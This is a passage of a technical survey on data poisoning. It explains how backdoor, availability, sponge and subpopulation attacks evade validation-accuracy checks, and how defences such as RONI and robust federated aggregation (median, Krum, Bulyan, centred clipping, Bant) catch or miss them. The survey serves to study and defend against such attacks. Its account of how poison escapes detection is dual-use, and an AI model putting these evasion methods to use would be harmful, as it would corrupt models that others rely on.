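When the participants' data was fairly similar, the attack lowered clean accuracy from 90.08% to 89.87% on Fashion-MNIST and from 76.52% to 75.72% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked on 64% of triggered images in Fashion-MNIST and 90% in CIFAR-10. When the participants' data differed most, accuracy without any attack was 88.02% on Fashion-MNIST and 72.27% on CIFAR-10. Differences in the data therefore lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while the backdoor lowered it by less than one. Someone using validation accuracy to look for this attacker would have been more likely to investigate the honest participants.

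### Testing each training message

According to the NIST (2025) taxonomy, availability poisoning is "usually detectable" through standard metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, because it lowers them substantially. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu call convergence attacks easy to detect "to some extent". The taxonomy adds that a developer may not want to wait until testing or deployment to discover an attack, so many defences try to keep the poison out of the training data.

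Barreno and colleagues tested one such defence on the SpamBayes filter. They called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, although NIST expands the abbreviation as "Region of Non-Interest". It applies an accuracy test to each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. From mail already in the training collection, draw 100 messages for training and another 100, with known labels, as a quiz set.
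2. Train one filter on the 100 training messages and a second filter on the same messages plus the new one.
3. Compare how many legitimate messages and how many spam messages in the quiz set each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with two more draws and average the changes.
5. Reject the new message if either kind of quiz message suffers an unusually large loss. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median change caused by 50 messages from the existing collection.

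The quiz set is a small validation set. The small training sets also help, because a single message is about 1% of the data and can have a measurable effect.

On ordinary mail, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of spam. A filter trained on the remaining messages recognised slightly less of the legitimate mail (95% instead of 97%) but more of the spam (87% instead of 80%). Barreno and colleagues suggest that some harmless training messages make the filter less accurate overall. The main drawback was computing time, which rose about a hundredfold in their unoptimised version. They also warn that RONI might reject a new type of spam, even when a user has labelled it correctly, because it looks unlike earlier spam.

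RONI rejected every message in the dictionary attack, which had left the filter almost useless. Each message had changed the error rates by more than five standard deviations from the median. With those messages rejected, the filter again recognised 95% of legitimate mail.

Barreno and colleagues then tried a focused attack, which aims to block one email that the victim has not yet received. The attacker guesses some of the words that email will contain and sends spam that includes them. The researchers ran this attack on 35 target emails, with attack messages making up 1% of the training mail. The table shows how often the filter still classified the target as legitimate.

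| Share of the target's words guessed | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target email's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, about four in five target emails did not get through as legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues say the likely explanation is that a dictionary message affects so many words that the damage shows up in almost any quiz set, whereas a focused message affects one future email, which may have little in common with the quiz messages. As the attacker guesses more words, the overlap with other mail grows and RONI catches more of the attack.

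In their classification, both are availability attacks and differ only in specificity. Results on the quiz set therefore depended on how widely the harm spread, regardless of whether the filter was blocking good mail or admitting bad mail. In the earlier notation, the dictionary attack has a large P(S) and the focused attack a small one.

The same test can miss narrow attacks that let something harmful through. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) examines 97 successful attacks that each made an Android malware detector miss one chosen app. RONI detected none of the poisoned training examples used in these attacks.

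## When does the validation rule fail?

A broad attack can leave validation accuracy looking normal if the validation set is poisoned too, if nobody knows what accuracy the model should have reached, or if the attack harms something other than accuracy. The rule also fails for some targeted attacks, which do lower accuracy.

### When the validation set is poisoned too

If an attacker has altered every example in a dataset, the ones that the developer holds out for validation carry the same poison.

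Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, designed data that works this way, although they meant it as protection. They wanted people to be able to post photos online that companies could not use to train face recognition models. Their method adds noise to each image but keeps the label. No pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. Most convergence attacks look for data that raises the model's loss, but this noise lowers it:

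1. Train a network on the noisy images for a few steps.
2. Adjust each image's noise so that the network's loss on that image falls.
3. Repeat until the network makes almost no errors on the noisy images.

When a model has almost no error on an image, that image produces almost no gradient. So if the model can predict the label from added noise alone, the rest of the image has little effect on the weights. When Huang and colleagues added such noise to all of CIFAR-10's training images, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.8% to 19.9%.

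Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, examined the noise from four attacks of this type separately from the images. A linear model matched at least 91.5% of the noise patterns to their labels, and for most of the attacks it matched all of them. The same kind of model fitted only 49.9% of clean images. The noise is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label and is much easier to learn than image content such as the shape of a bird. To check whether an easy feature is enough, Yu and colleagues generated noise from random numbers in under three seconds, without using the images. Training on images with this noise added reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images to 13.5%.

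A developer who validates on the same poisoned data will not see this failure, because the validation set contains no clean images. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) trained networks on data from five such attacks and tested them on both poisoned and clean images. With the noise of Huang and colleagues, accuracy was 99.99% on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones, about the same as random guessing. With the other four attacks, accuracy was at least 99.98% on poisoned images and between 10% and 15% on clean ones.

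Someone familiar with CIFAR-10 would find 99.99% suspiciously high. For an unfamiliar dataset, Zhu and colleagues suggest training a very simple network on the data and treating the data as poisoned if the network fits more than about 70% of it. A linear network fits only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10. Random cropping and flipping can hide the shortcut from a linear network, so Zhu and colleagues use a two-layer network in that case. A 70% cut-off could then flag clean data as poisoned, because the two-layer network that Yu and colleagues trained fitted 70.1% of clean images.

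The attack also depends on poisoning nearly everything. Huang and colleagues varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images that carried the noise:

| Share with noise | Clean accuracy, trained on all images | Clean accuracy, trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
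| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The noisy images add little to what the model learns, but they don't stop it from learning from the clean ones. They can still distort its measured accuracy. If the model classifies almost all noisy images correctly, its accuracy on a validation set that is also 80% noisy images would be about 97%, when its true accuracy is 87%.

A small set of trusted examples is enough to detect an extreme loss of accuracy. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes a defender has 250 guaranteed clean examples, because trusted people could produce or check that many by hand. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 250 examples is 1.4 percentage points. The defender would immediately notice a model that got 20% on clean images, but not one that had lost two points.

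Contaminating 1% of the trusted set can shift an accuracy figure by about one point at most. A few bad examples matter much more to defences that use the trusted set to learn what clean data look like. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that a single poisoned example made one such detector perform worse than a random baseline.

### When the drop is too small to notice

Two training runs on the same clean data rarely reach exactly the same accuracy, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of examples. With 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points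 and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. With 4 passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the gap was 6.6 points.

For the long runs, little of this variation reflects a real difference in quality. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the runs scoring in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Each run misclassifies a slightly different set of hard images. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data, can be less stable. Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), another fine-tuning project, found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

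This variation can mask a weak convergence attack. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91%. A developer comparing one run from before the poisoning with one from after could not attribute a half-point drop to an attacker. Lu and colleagues' label flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.16 points, about one standard deviation in Jordan's long runs. Attacks this weak do limited harm, although a half-point drop from Jordan's average accuracy would still increase errors by about 9%.

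Averaging several runs reduces the noise but doesn't reveal the poison. Every run uses the same poisoned data, so the average only gives a more precise estimate of the poisoned model's accuracy.

On a well-known benchmark, published results provide a baseline, so anyone who checked them would notice the roughly five points that ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10 to Lu and colleagues' strongest attack. A hospital that trains its first classifier on its own scans has no such baseline. An accuracy of 89% could be due to poison, blurred scans, careless labels or a poor choice of network. Training a second model on a small trusted subset gives only a lower bound on the accuracy that clean data would allow. In the table above, training on a fifth of CIFAR-10 gave 84.30% accuracy, about ten points less than training on the full clean dataset, so a poisoned model could lose several points and still beat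 the trusted one.

### When the harm isn't in the answers

Sponge poisoning makes a model expensive to run. Many neurons in an ordinary network output exactly zero for any given input, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, trained networks to produce as few zeros as possible while still answering correctly. Their attacker controls a small share of the training updates, as a dishonest outside trainer or a participant in federated learning might. In those updates, the attacker replaces the usual loss with

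loss − λ × (approximate number of non-zero outputs)

A larger λ puts more weight on wasting energy. Counting non-zero outputs directly would give no useful gradient, so each output φ instead contributes φ² / (φ² + σ), where σ is a tiny constant. With σ = 0.0001, an output of 0 counts as 0 and an output of 0.1 counts as about 0.99.

The table shows the stronger version of the attack, with the attacker controlling 15% of the updates. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images, and CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face images.

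| Dataset and network | Clean model's accuracy | Poisoned model's accuracy | Energy use relative to clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 1.30 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 1.26 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 1.35 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 1.46 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 1.57 |

On CelebA, the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones. The energy figures come from a simulated chip, and the attack should matter much less on hardware that doesn't skip zeros. A customer could measure energy use before accepting a model, but would have to know what is normal. Skipping zeros saved 37% of the energy in the clean VGG16 network for CelebA, but only 23% in the clean ResNet-18 for GTSRB. If the customer sets a limit, the attacker can lower λ to stay under it.

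Poison can also make a model easier to fool later. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked a method that comes with a guarantee. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the leading class wins a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up a share p₂, no change to the image smaller than r can alter the answer:

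r = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.32. If poisoning narrows the vote to 60% against 40%, r falls to 0.06, but the answer and the accuracy stay the same.

In practice, accuracy fell too. Mehra and colleagues made imperceptible changes to the training images of ships in CIFAR-10, which reduced the average radius for ships from 0.52 to 0.06 and the smoothed model's accuracy on ships from 86% to 27%. Ships are a tenth of the test set, so this alone would lower overall accuracy by almost six points. In one of their MNIST experiments, the average radius for the digit 8 fell from 1.48 to 0.73, and accuracy on that digit fell from 99% to 91%. That would lower overall accuracy by less than one point.

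*Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes a clearer case of hidden harm. Its clean and poisoned models both had a validation accuracy of 72%, but the poisoned one was much less robust to three standard methods of altering inputs to cause errors, and more sensitive to random noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, a clean VGG16 network scored 80% and a poisoned one 45%. A developer could therefore catch this attack by adding noise to the validation images, which is easy and doesn't require knowing how the attacker made the poison.

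### Targeted attacks that lower accuracy

A targeted attack lowers measured accuracy if the planted errors spread to ordinary inputs. The drop can be large. Under one aggregation rule, Baruch and colleagues' backdoor lowered a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. One plausible reason is that a small model has less spare capacity to learn the backdoor as well as its main task.

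*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) measured spillover for a type of attack between targeted and convergence attacks. A subpopulation attack tries to cause errors on one subgroup of ordinary inputs, such as photographs of people over 60, without affecting other inputs. It needs no trigger and works even on members of the subgroup that the attacker has never seen. It becomes a chosen-input attack if the subgroup is a single input, and a convergence attack if the subgroup includes every input.

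In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the victim trained on 25,000 images and the attacker had a different 25,000. The attacker trained a network, used its last-layer features to sort images into 100 clusters, and picked one cluster as the subgroup to attack. The attacker added images from that cluster to the victim's training data, all with the same wrong label. When the victim trained a large network, 126 added images raised the error rate on one subgroup by 74 percentage points.

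The next table gives averages for the five subgroups that suffered most in each experiment, when the attacker added about as many poisoned examples as the subgroup had clean ones. UTKFace contains faces labelled by gender, IMDB contains film reviews and UCI Adult contains census records.

| Dataset | Model | Extra errors in the subgroup (points) | Extra errors elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
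| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer trained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | BERT, last layers trained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all layers trained | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | Small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |

These figures only weakly support the idea that small models suffer more spillover. On CIFAR-10, the attack did only half as much damage to the subgroup in the small network as in the large one, but the two networks lost as much accuracy as each other elsewhere. The face results show the opposite pattern, but both rows use the same large network and differ only in how much of it the victim retrained.

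Subgroups also differ in how easy they are to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that this difficulty still varied widely on the census data under attacks stronger than label flipping.

### How large a subgroup has to be

Let s be the subgroup's share of ordinary inputs, T the increase in its error rate, and C the increase for everyone else. Then

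fall in overall accuracy = s × T + (1 − s) × C

Without spillover, C is zero, and the fall reaches size d when s = d / T. The table shows how large the subgroup must be in that case.

| Increase in the subgroup's error rate | Share needed for a 0.5-point fall | For a 1-point fall | For a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 50 points | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 74 points | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
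| 100 points | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Changing the random seed can shift accuracy by about half a percentage point. An attack that affects fewer than one person in 200 is therefore very hard to detect from overall accuracy, even if the model gets every one of those people wrong.

An attack on selected classes can lower overall accuracy by less than a point or by several points. Huang and colleagues added their noise to the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face collection. The model recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photos and everyone else in 86%. If each person has the same number of photos, the attack lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues repeated the attack on one whole class of CIFAR-10, a tenth of the images. Accuracy was 2.4% on that class and 94.6% on the other nine, so overall accuracy fell by about nine points.

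Spillover to inputs outside the targeted subgroup can lower overall accuracy more than the intended damage does. With the large CIFAR-10 network's average figures, an attack on a subgroup that makes up 1% of the inputs lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points through errors on the subgroup and by 1.3 points through errors on the other 99%. A more precise attack would harm the subgroup just as much without most of the visible drop.

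### Accuracy for each group

A developer can respond by calculating accuracy separately for each group. This works well when the developer has the right groups, because severe damage shows up even in a tiny sample. For a group with 20 validation examples and a normal accuracy of 86%, the standard error is 7.8 points, so a fall of 74 points is more than nine standard errors. Accuracy by class would expose the attacks on ships and on a single CIFAR-10 class. In the census data, one of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. A breakdown by race, sex and education would show this drop.

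But the developer has to guess how to divide the validation set into groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a set of 10,000 examples would average fewer than ten per group. If the developer tested them all at the usual 5% level, about 50 groups would look damaged by chance. Each group also needs its own baseline, since a model may do badly on some groups without any attack.

The attacker's subgroup may not match any recorded attribute. In the study by Jagielski and colleagues, one cluster of faces consisted mostly of older white men. A developer could cluster the validation images similarly, but the clusters might not match the attacker's. When Jagielski and colleagues divided the data into 400 clusters, some had no members in the test set. A backdoor is the extreme case, since its subgroup consists of the inputs that carry the trigger.

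Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, for some learning methods, no automatic defence can prevent these attacks. They assume that the data consist of k separate subgroups and that the model gives each subgroup the label held by most of its own training examples. With n training examples, the smallest subgroup has at most n/k. The attacker adds a copy of each example in that subgroup with its label reversed. The training data then contain two equally large sets with opposite labels and nothing to show which set is genuine, so the learner can only guess. With 25,000 training examples and 100 subgroups, 250 poisoned examples are always enough. Fewer are enough if some subgroups are rare. With 1,000 training examples and a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

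Real networks don't follow this model exactly. Even when the attacker added twice as many poisoned examples as the subgroup had clean ones, no subgroup's accuracy fell to zero. The proof also assumes that nobody checks the labels. A person who looked at the two sets could often tell which labels were right. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated validation set might get around the result if its designers know which subgroups an attacker might choose.

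The following table gives an example of each combination of broad or narrow harm with visible or hidden damage.

| | Validation accuracy falls | Validation accuracy looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Broad harm | The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter block most legitimate mail | Unlearnable examples, when the validation images come from the same poisoned source |
| Narrow harm | Baruch and colleagues' backdoor in a small CIFAR-10 network | Gu and colleagues' single-pixel backdoor in a digit classifier |

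## How are convergence attacks detected and contained?

Most defences work during training, because by the time a developer sees validation accuracy fall, the computing time has usually been used. The drop also doesn't show which data or participant caused it, and the damage can outlast the attack. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes a disruption that lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training data) early in a run and spoiled the next 950.

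### Watching the run

In each round, a server can record the loss, the validation accuracy and the size of every update. If the loss jumps or accuracy starts to fall, the server can roll back to weights saved before the problem began, exclude suspected attackers and resume training. If it saves weights every 50 rounds and detects the problem immediately, it loses at most 50 rounds of work. But if the damage builds up slowly, the last several saved copies may contain it too.

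Finding the suspect participants is harder because a federated server can't check their data for wrong labels. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the server has to judge participants by the models they send instead. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) measures how far each participant's model has moved from the previous shared model. It then fits a normal curve to these distances and excludes outliers by the three-sigma rule, which flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean.

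A plain three-sigma rule doesn't work in the earlier example, in which nine workers send about +1 and an attacker sends −19. The distances are nine 1s and a 19, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4. The attacker's distance is exactly three standard deviations above the mean, and a larger update wouldn't change that, because it would raise the standard deviation in proportion. Among n participants, a single outlier can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so the rule needs at least eleven participants to catch a lone attacker.

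Other monitors learn what normal updates look like. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) trains a model to compress and reconstruct updates. Malicious updates produce much larger reconstruction errors, so the server leaves out any update whose error exceeds a threshold and averages the rest.

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the loss that each participant reports. In its experiment, every participant's reported loss followed a steady trend until one participant began manipulating its reports, which then spiked. The server gave that participant less weight for several rounds. But an attacker who reports a believable loss while sending bad updates might not cause any spikes. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) objects to reputation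 schemes in general because they have to trust the statistics that workers report. It also calls permanent exclusion a high-risk decision. If the server wrongly bans an honest hospital, for example, the model never learns from that hospital's patients again.

### Replacing the average

A server can combine updates in a way that limits the influence of a few bad ones, without identifying the attackers. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weighted sum can do this, so robust aggregation rules sort, select or discard updates instead.

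To compare the rules, suppose the honest updates in the ten-worker example are 0.8, 0.9, five 1.0s, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0, but including the attacker's −19 lowers the plain average to −1. Below, n is the number of workers, f is the number of bad workers that the server allows for, and xᵢ is the update from worker i.

**Coordinate-wise median.** For each model weight separately, the server takes the median of the n proposed changes:

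output for weight k = median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ)

The fifth and sixth of the ten sorted values are both 1.0, so the result is 1.0.

**Trimmed mean.** For each weight, the server removes the largest and smallest share β of the values and averages the others:

output for weight k = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × n)

With β = 0.1, it removes −19 and 1.2. The other eight values average 0.975.

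**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues designed this rule to choose one worker's whole update. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the update with the lowest score:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

With f = 1, Krum scores each update by its distance from its seven nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.06, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.10, those of 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.30, and the attacker's scores about 2,788. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

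Krum protects against collusion by scoring each update only on its distance to its nearest neighbours. If the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it would always pick the one closest to the plain average, which colluding attackers can shift. For example, if eight honest workers send +1, one attacker sends −17 and a second sends −1, the average is −1 and the server picks the second attacker's update. Krum with f = 2 counts six neighbours, so the honest updates score 0 and the second attacker's scores 24. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so it chooses an honest one.

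**Bulyan.** This rule, from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, combines selection with trimming. In the version that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out, the server uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 updates. For each weight, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to it:

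output for weight k = average of the n − 4f − 2 selected values nearest to their median

With f = 1, the server selects six updates and averages four values. At least four of the six are 1.0, so the average is 1.0.

The rules differ more in how many attackers they allow.

| Rule | Result in the example | Condition | Most bad workers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | – | 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half are bad | 4 |
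| Trimmed mean, β = 0.1 | 0.975 | The bad share is at most β | 1 (or 4 with β = 0.4) |
| Krum | 1.0 | 2f + 2 < n | 3 |
| Bulyan | 1.0 | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 1 |

Only the median works without an estimate of the number of attackers. Setting f or β too high gives more protection against attack but discards more honest updates. At β = 0.4, the trimmed mean uses two of the ten values for each weight. Krum always uses only one worker's update, and it is slower when there are many workers because it compares every pair of updates.

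### What the convergence guarantees promise

Tolerating an attacker means that the output stays near the honest updates, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how close to the best weights training gets with the median and the trimmed mean. For n workers with k examples each, of whom a share α are bad, the final distance from the best weights is roughly proportional to

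α/√k + 1/√(k × n)

for the trimmed mean. The median adds a third term, 1/k, which matters when each worker has little data. These results are for losses with a single bowl, and no method can improve on the two terms above by more than constants and logarithms.

The 1/√(k × n) term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and α/√k is the error the attackers add. Suppose 1,000 workers have 1,000 examples each and 10% of the workers are bad. The attackers' term is about 0.0032 and the ordinary term is 0.001. With 4,000 workers, still 10% bad, the ordinary term falls to 0.0005 but the attackers' term stays the same. Only more data per worker or a smaller share of bad workers reduces the attackers' term.

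Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on MNIST with 40 workers. Two workers (5%) trained on reversed labels, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8.

| Logistic regression on MNIST | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 88.0% |
| Plain average, 5% bad workers | 76.8% |
| Median, 5% bad workers | 87.2% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% bad workers | 86.9% |

Both rules recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, although the experiment falls well outside the conditions of the median's proof. That proof requires the number of workers to exceed four times the number of model parameters, multiplied by a logarithm. For the digit classifier's 7,850 parameters, that means more than 31,000 workers. The bound for the trimmed mean has no such condition but grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*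 (2022) adds that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can exceed the best possible error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient if the gradient is long enough compared with the noise in one worker's estimate. By their formula, with ten workers the gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as the typical noise if one worker is bad, and 9.1 times if three are. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails unless the workers reduce the noise by using larger batches, which must be four times as large to halve it.

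In large models, attackers can also evade any rule based on total distance by putting a large error in a single coordinate. If honest updates differ from the true gradient by about 0.01 in each of a million coordinates, their total distance from it is about 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. An update with an error of 10 in one coordinate and none elsewhere is no further away, although that error is a thousand times the normal spread. Bulyan therefore takes a median for each weight after using Krum. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* proves that this limits the error an attacker can introduce in each coordinate to the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

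None of this stopped the attack by Baruch and colleagues, whose small changes did more damage under trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan than under the plain average. At most 12 of the 51 workers were malicious, the maximum that Bulyan's condition allows.

### Small errors in the same direction

In the ten-worker example, the trimmed mean returned 0.975 instead of the honest average of 1.0. It would have returned the same number if the attacker had sent 0.7, which looks almost normal. A shift this small is harmless in one round, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. Near the end of training, when the honest updates average about zero, the repeated shift keeps pushing the weight away from its best value.

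Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule which looks at each round in isolation can fully correct this. Their theorem covers any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in every round, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For some problems with a single bowl, the loss then stays above its minimum by an amount of at least the order of

δ × σ² / μ

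however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of bad workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. In any one round, a slightly low update could come from an honest worker who drew an unusual batch. Only a record of who sent what reveals that the same worker is low every time.

Their remedy has each worker send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of the latest gradient:

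new mᵢ = (1 − β) × gᵢ + β × old mᵢ

The factor β here is unrelated to the one in the trimmed mean. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attacker's gradient is always 0.5 too low. If the honest gradients follow a normal curve, about one honest worker in six is at least that low in a single round. With β = 0.9, most of the chance variation in honest workers' gradients cancels out over time, and their standard deviation falls to about 0.11. The attacker's shift is still 0.5, which is now more than four standard deviations.

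The server combines the running averages with a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result v and shortens any deviation longer than a radius τ:

output = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest updates in the example pass unchanged, while the attacker's deviation shrinks from −20 to −0.5. The result is 0.95, and it would be the same if the attacker sent an update of −1,000,000.

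With suitable settings, momentum and centred clipping together remove the permanent error. The proof covers up to 10% bad workers. With n workers, a fraction δ of them bad, the bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to √((1/n + δ) / T). With one bad worker in ten, 1/n + δ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so reaching the same bound takes about twice as many rounds as without an attacker. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them malicious, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without an attack.

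Momentum only works as a defense if workers have stable identities. If different workers can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result applies to every algorithm, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. The method is therefore better suited to training across ten hospitals than across a million phones. If a server picks 100 of a million phones per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds and has no useful history.

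### Honest participants with unusual data

Robust rules discount updates that differ from the majority, but honest updates also differ when participants have different data. Suppose that six of ten honest hospitals send 0 and the other four, which treat a different group of patients, send 2.5. The average is 1.0, but the median and Krum with f = 1 both return 0, ignoring four hospitals although nobody is attacking. The trimmed mean gives 0.94 with β = 0.1 but 0 with β = 0.4, so raising β to protect against more attackers also discards more honest information.

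Karimireddy and colleagues found this effect on an unbalanced version of MNIST, in which each class had half as many examples as the one before. They divided the data among 16 honest workers, each using a single image per step. In most rounds, the majority of gradients came from the two most common classes. Models trained with Krum or median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the data in those two classes, because they never learned the other eight. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

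Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, studied federated learning in which participants hold different kinds of data. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest participants and plotted the updates from six rounds. Many of the updates formed a dense cluster some distance from the average of all the honest updates, which the server is meant to estimate. Most defences treat densely packed updates as honest. They therefore misclassify honest participants outside the cluster as attackers and can accept malicious updates that resemble those inside it.

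Centred clipping also did worse in their comparison than in its original tests. Under six existing attacks on the ImageNet-12 dataset, it reached 11% to 21% accuracy, while six other defences reached 51% to 69%. The original tests gave all the workers similar data, which may explain part of the difference.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that no existing rule suits every situation. Their server switches between these rules during training and doesn't need to know the number of attackers or their method. Switching improved average accuracy and avoided the worst failures, but they still warn against treating existing defences as secure.

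### Scoring updates on trusted data

A server with a few trusted examples can test each update by applying it and checking whether the loss on those examples falls. Reject On Negative Impact applied the same idea to email messages. The test doesn't depend on the majority being honest.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, a paper from AAAI 2026, combine such a test with a memory of past behaviour. They call the loss on the trusted examples the trial function. In each round, the server does the following:

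1. Calculate each worker's contribution θᵢ, which is the trial loss now minus the trial loss after applying that worker's update alone.
2. Replace negative contributions with zero and divide each by the total, so that the contributions sum to 1.
3. Set each worker's trust score to (1 − β) × its old score + β × its new share.
4. Add up the updates, each multiplied by its trust score, but leave out every worker whose θᵢ is not positive.

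Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 0, with a best value of 5, and the trial loss is the squared distance from 5. An honest update of +1 lowers the loss from 25 to 16, a contribution of 9. The attacker's update of −19 raises it to 576, so the server ignores that update. If all ten workers begin with a score of 0.1 and β is 0.5, each honest worker's score rises to about 0.106 and the weight moves up by 0.95. The memory helps because an honest update from an unlucky batch can raise the trial loss. The server ignores that update for the round, but the worker keeps part of its score.

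The proofs require only one honest worker, which can be the server because it holds its own data. Convergence is slower when fewer workers are honest, and some error remains because the participants' data differ and the trial set is small. The proof for Bant also assumes that the trial loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), which isn't true of neural networks. A variant called AutoBant, which searches for the trust scores that minimise the trial loss, has a proof that covers non-convex losses.

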